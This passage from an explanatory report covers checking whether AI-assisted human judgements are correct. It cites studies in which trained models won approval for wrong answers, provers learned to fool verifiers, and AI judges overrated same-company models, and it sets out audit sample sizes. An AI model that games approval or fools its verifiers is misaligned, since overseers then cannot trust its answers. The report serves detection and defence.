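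Finding out whether assisted judgements are right requires fresh answers from the current model, checked by experts or by a reliable automatic test. All three of Wen and colleagues' models would have looked better if measured by approval alone, and only the reference answers showed that they weren't. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers became harder to fool as they learned from the prover's newest solutions. Kim and colleagues recommend using reference answers to calibrate each combination of model and AI judge separately, because a judge tends to overrate models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

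By the same calculation as for an audit, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the approval of wrong answers takes only about 80 wrong answers from before training and 80 from after it. If 40% of the model's answers are wrong, experts need to check about 200 answers each time. They should check them before seeing anything from the assistant, and the developer should keep these items out of the training data. Planted errors can add to the sample if someone keeps them up to date, since training may have already removed the errors copied from an earlier version of the model.

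If approval rises while accuracy on the fresh items stays flat, more training on the same labels will probably make the model worse. The developer can look at which wrong answers annotators approved, change the assistant to expose their errors, and collect new labels before training further.
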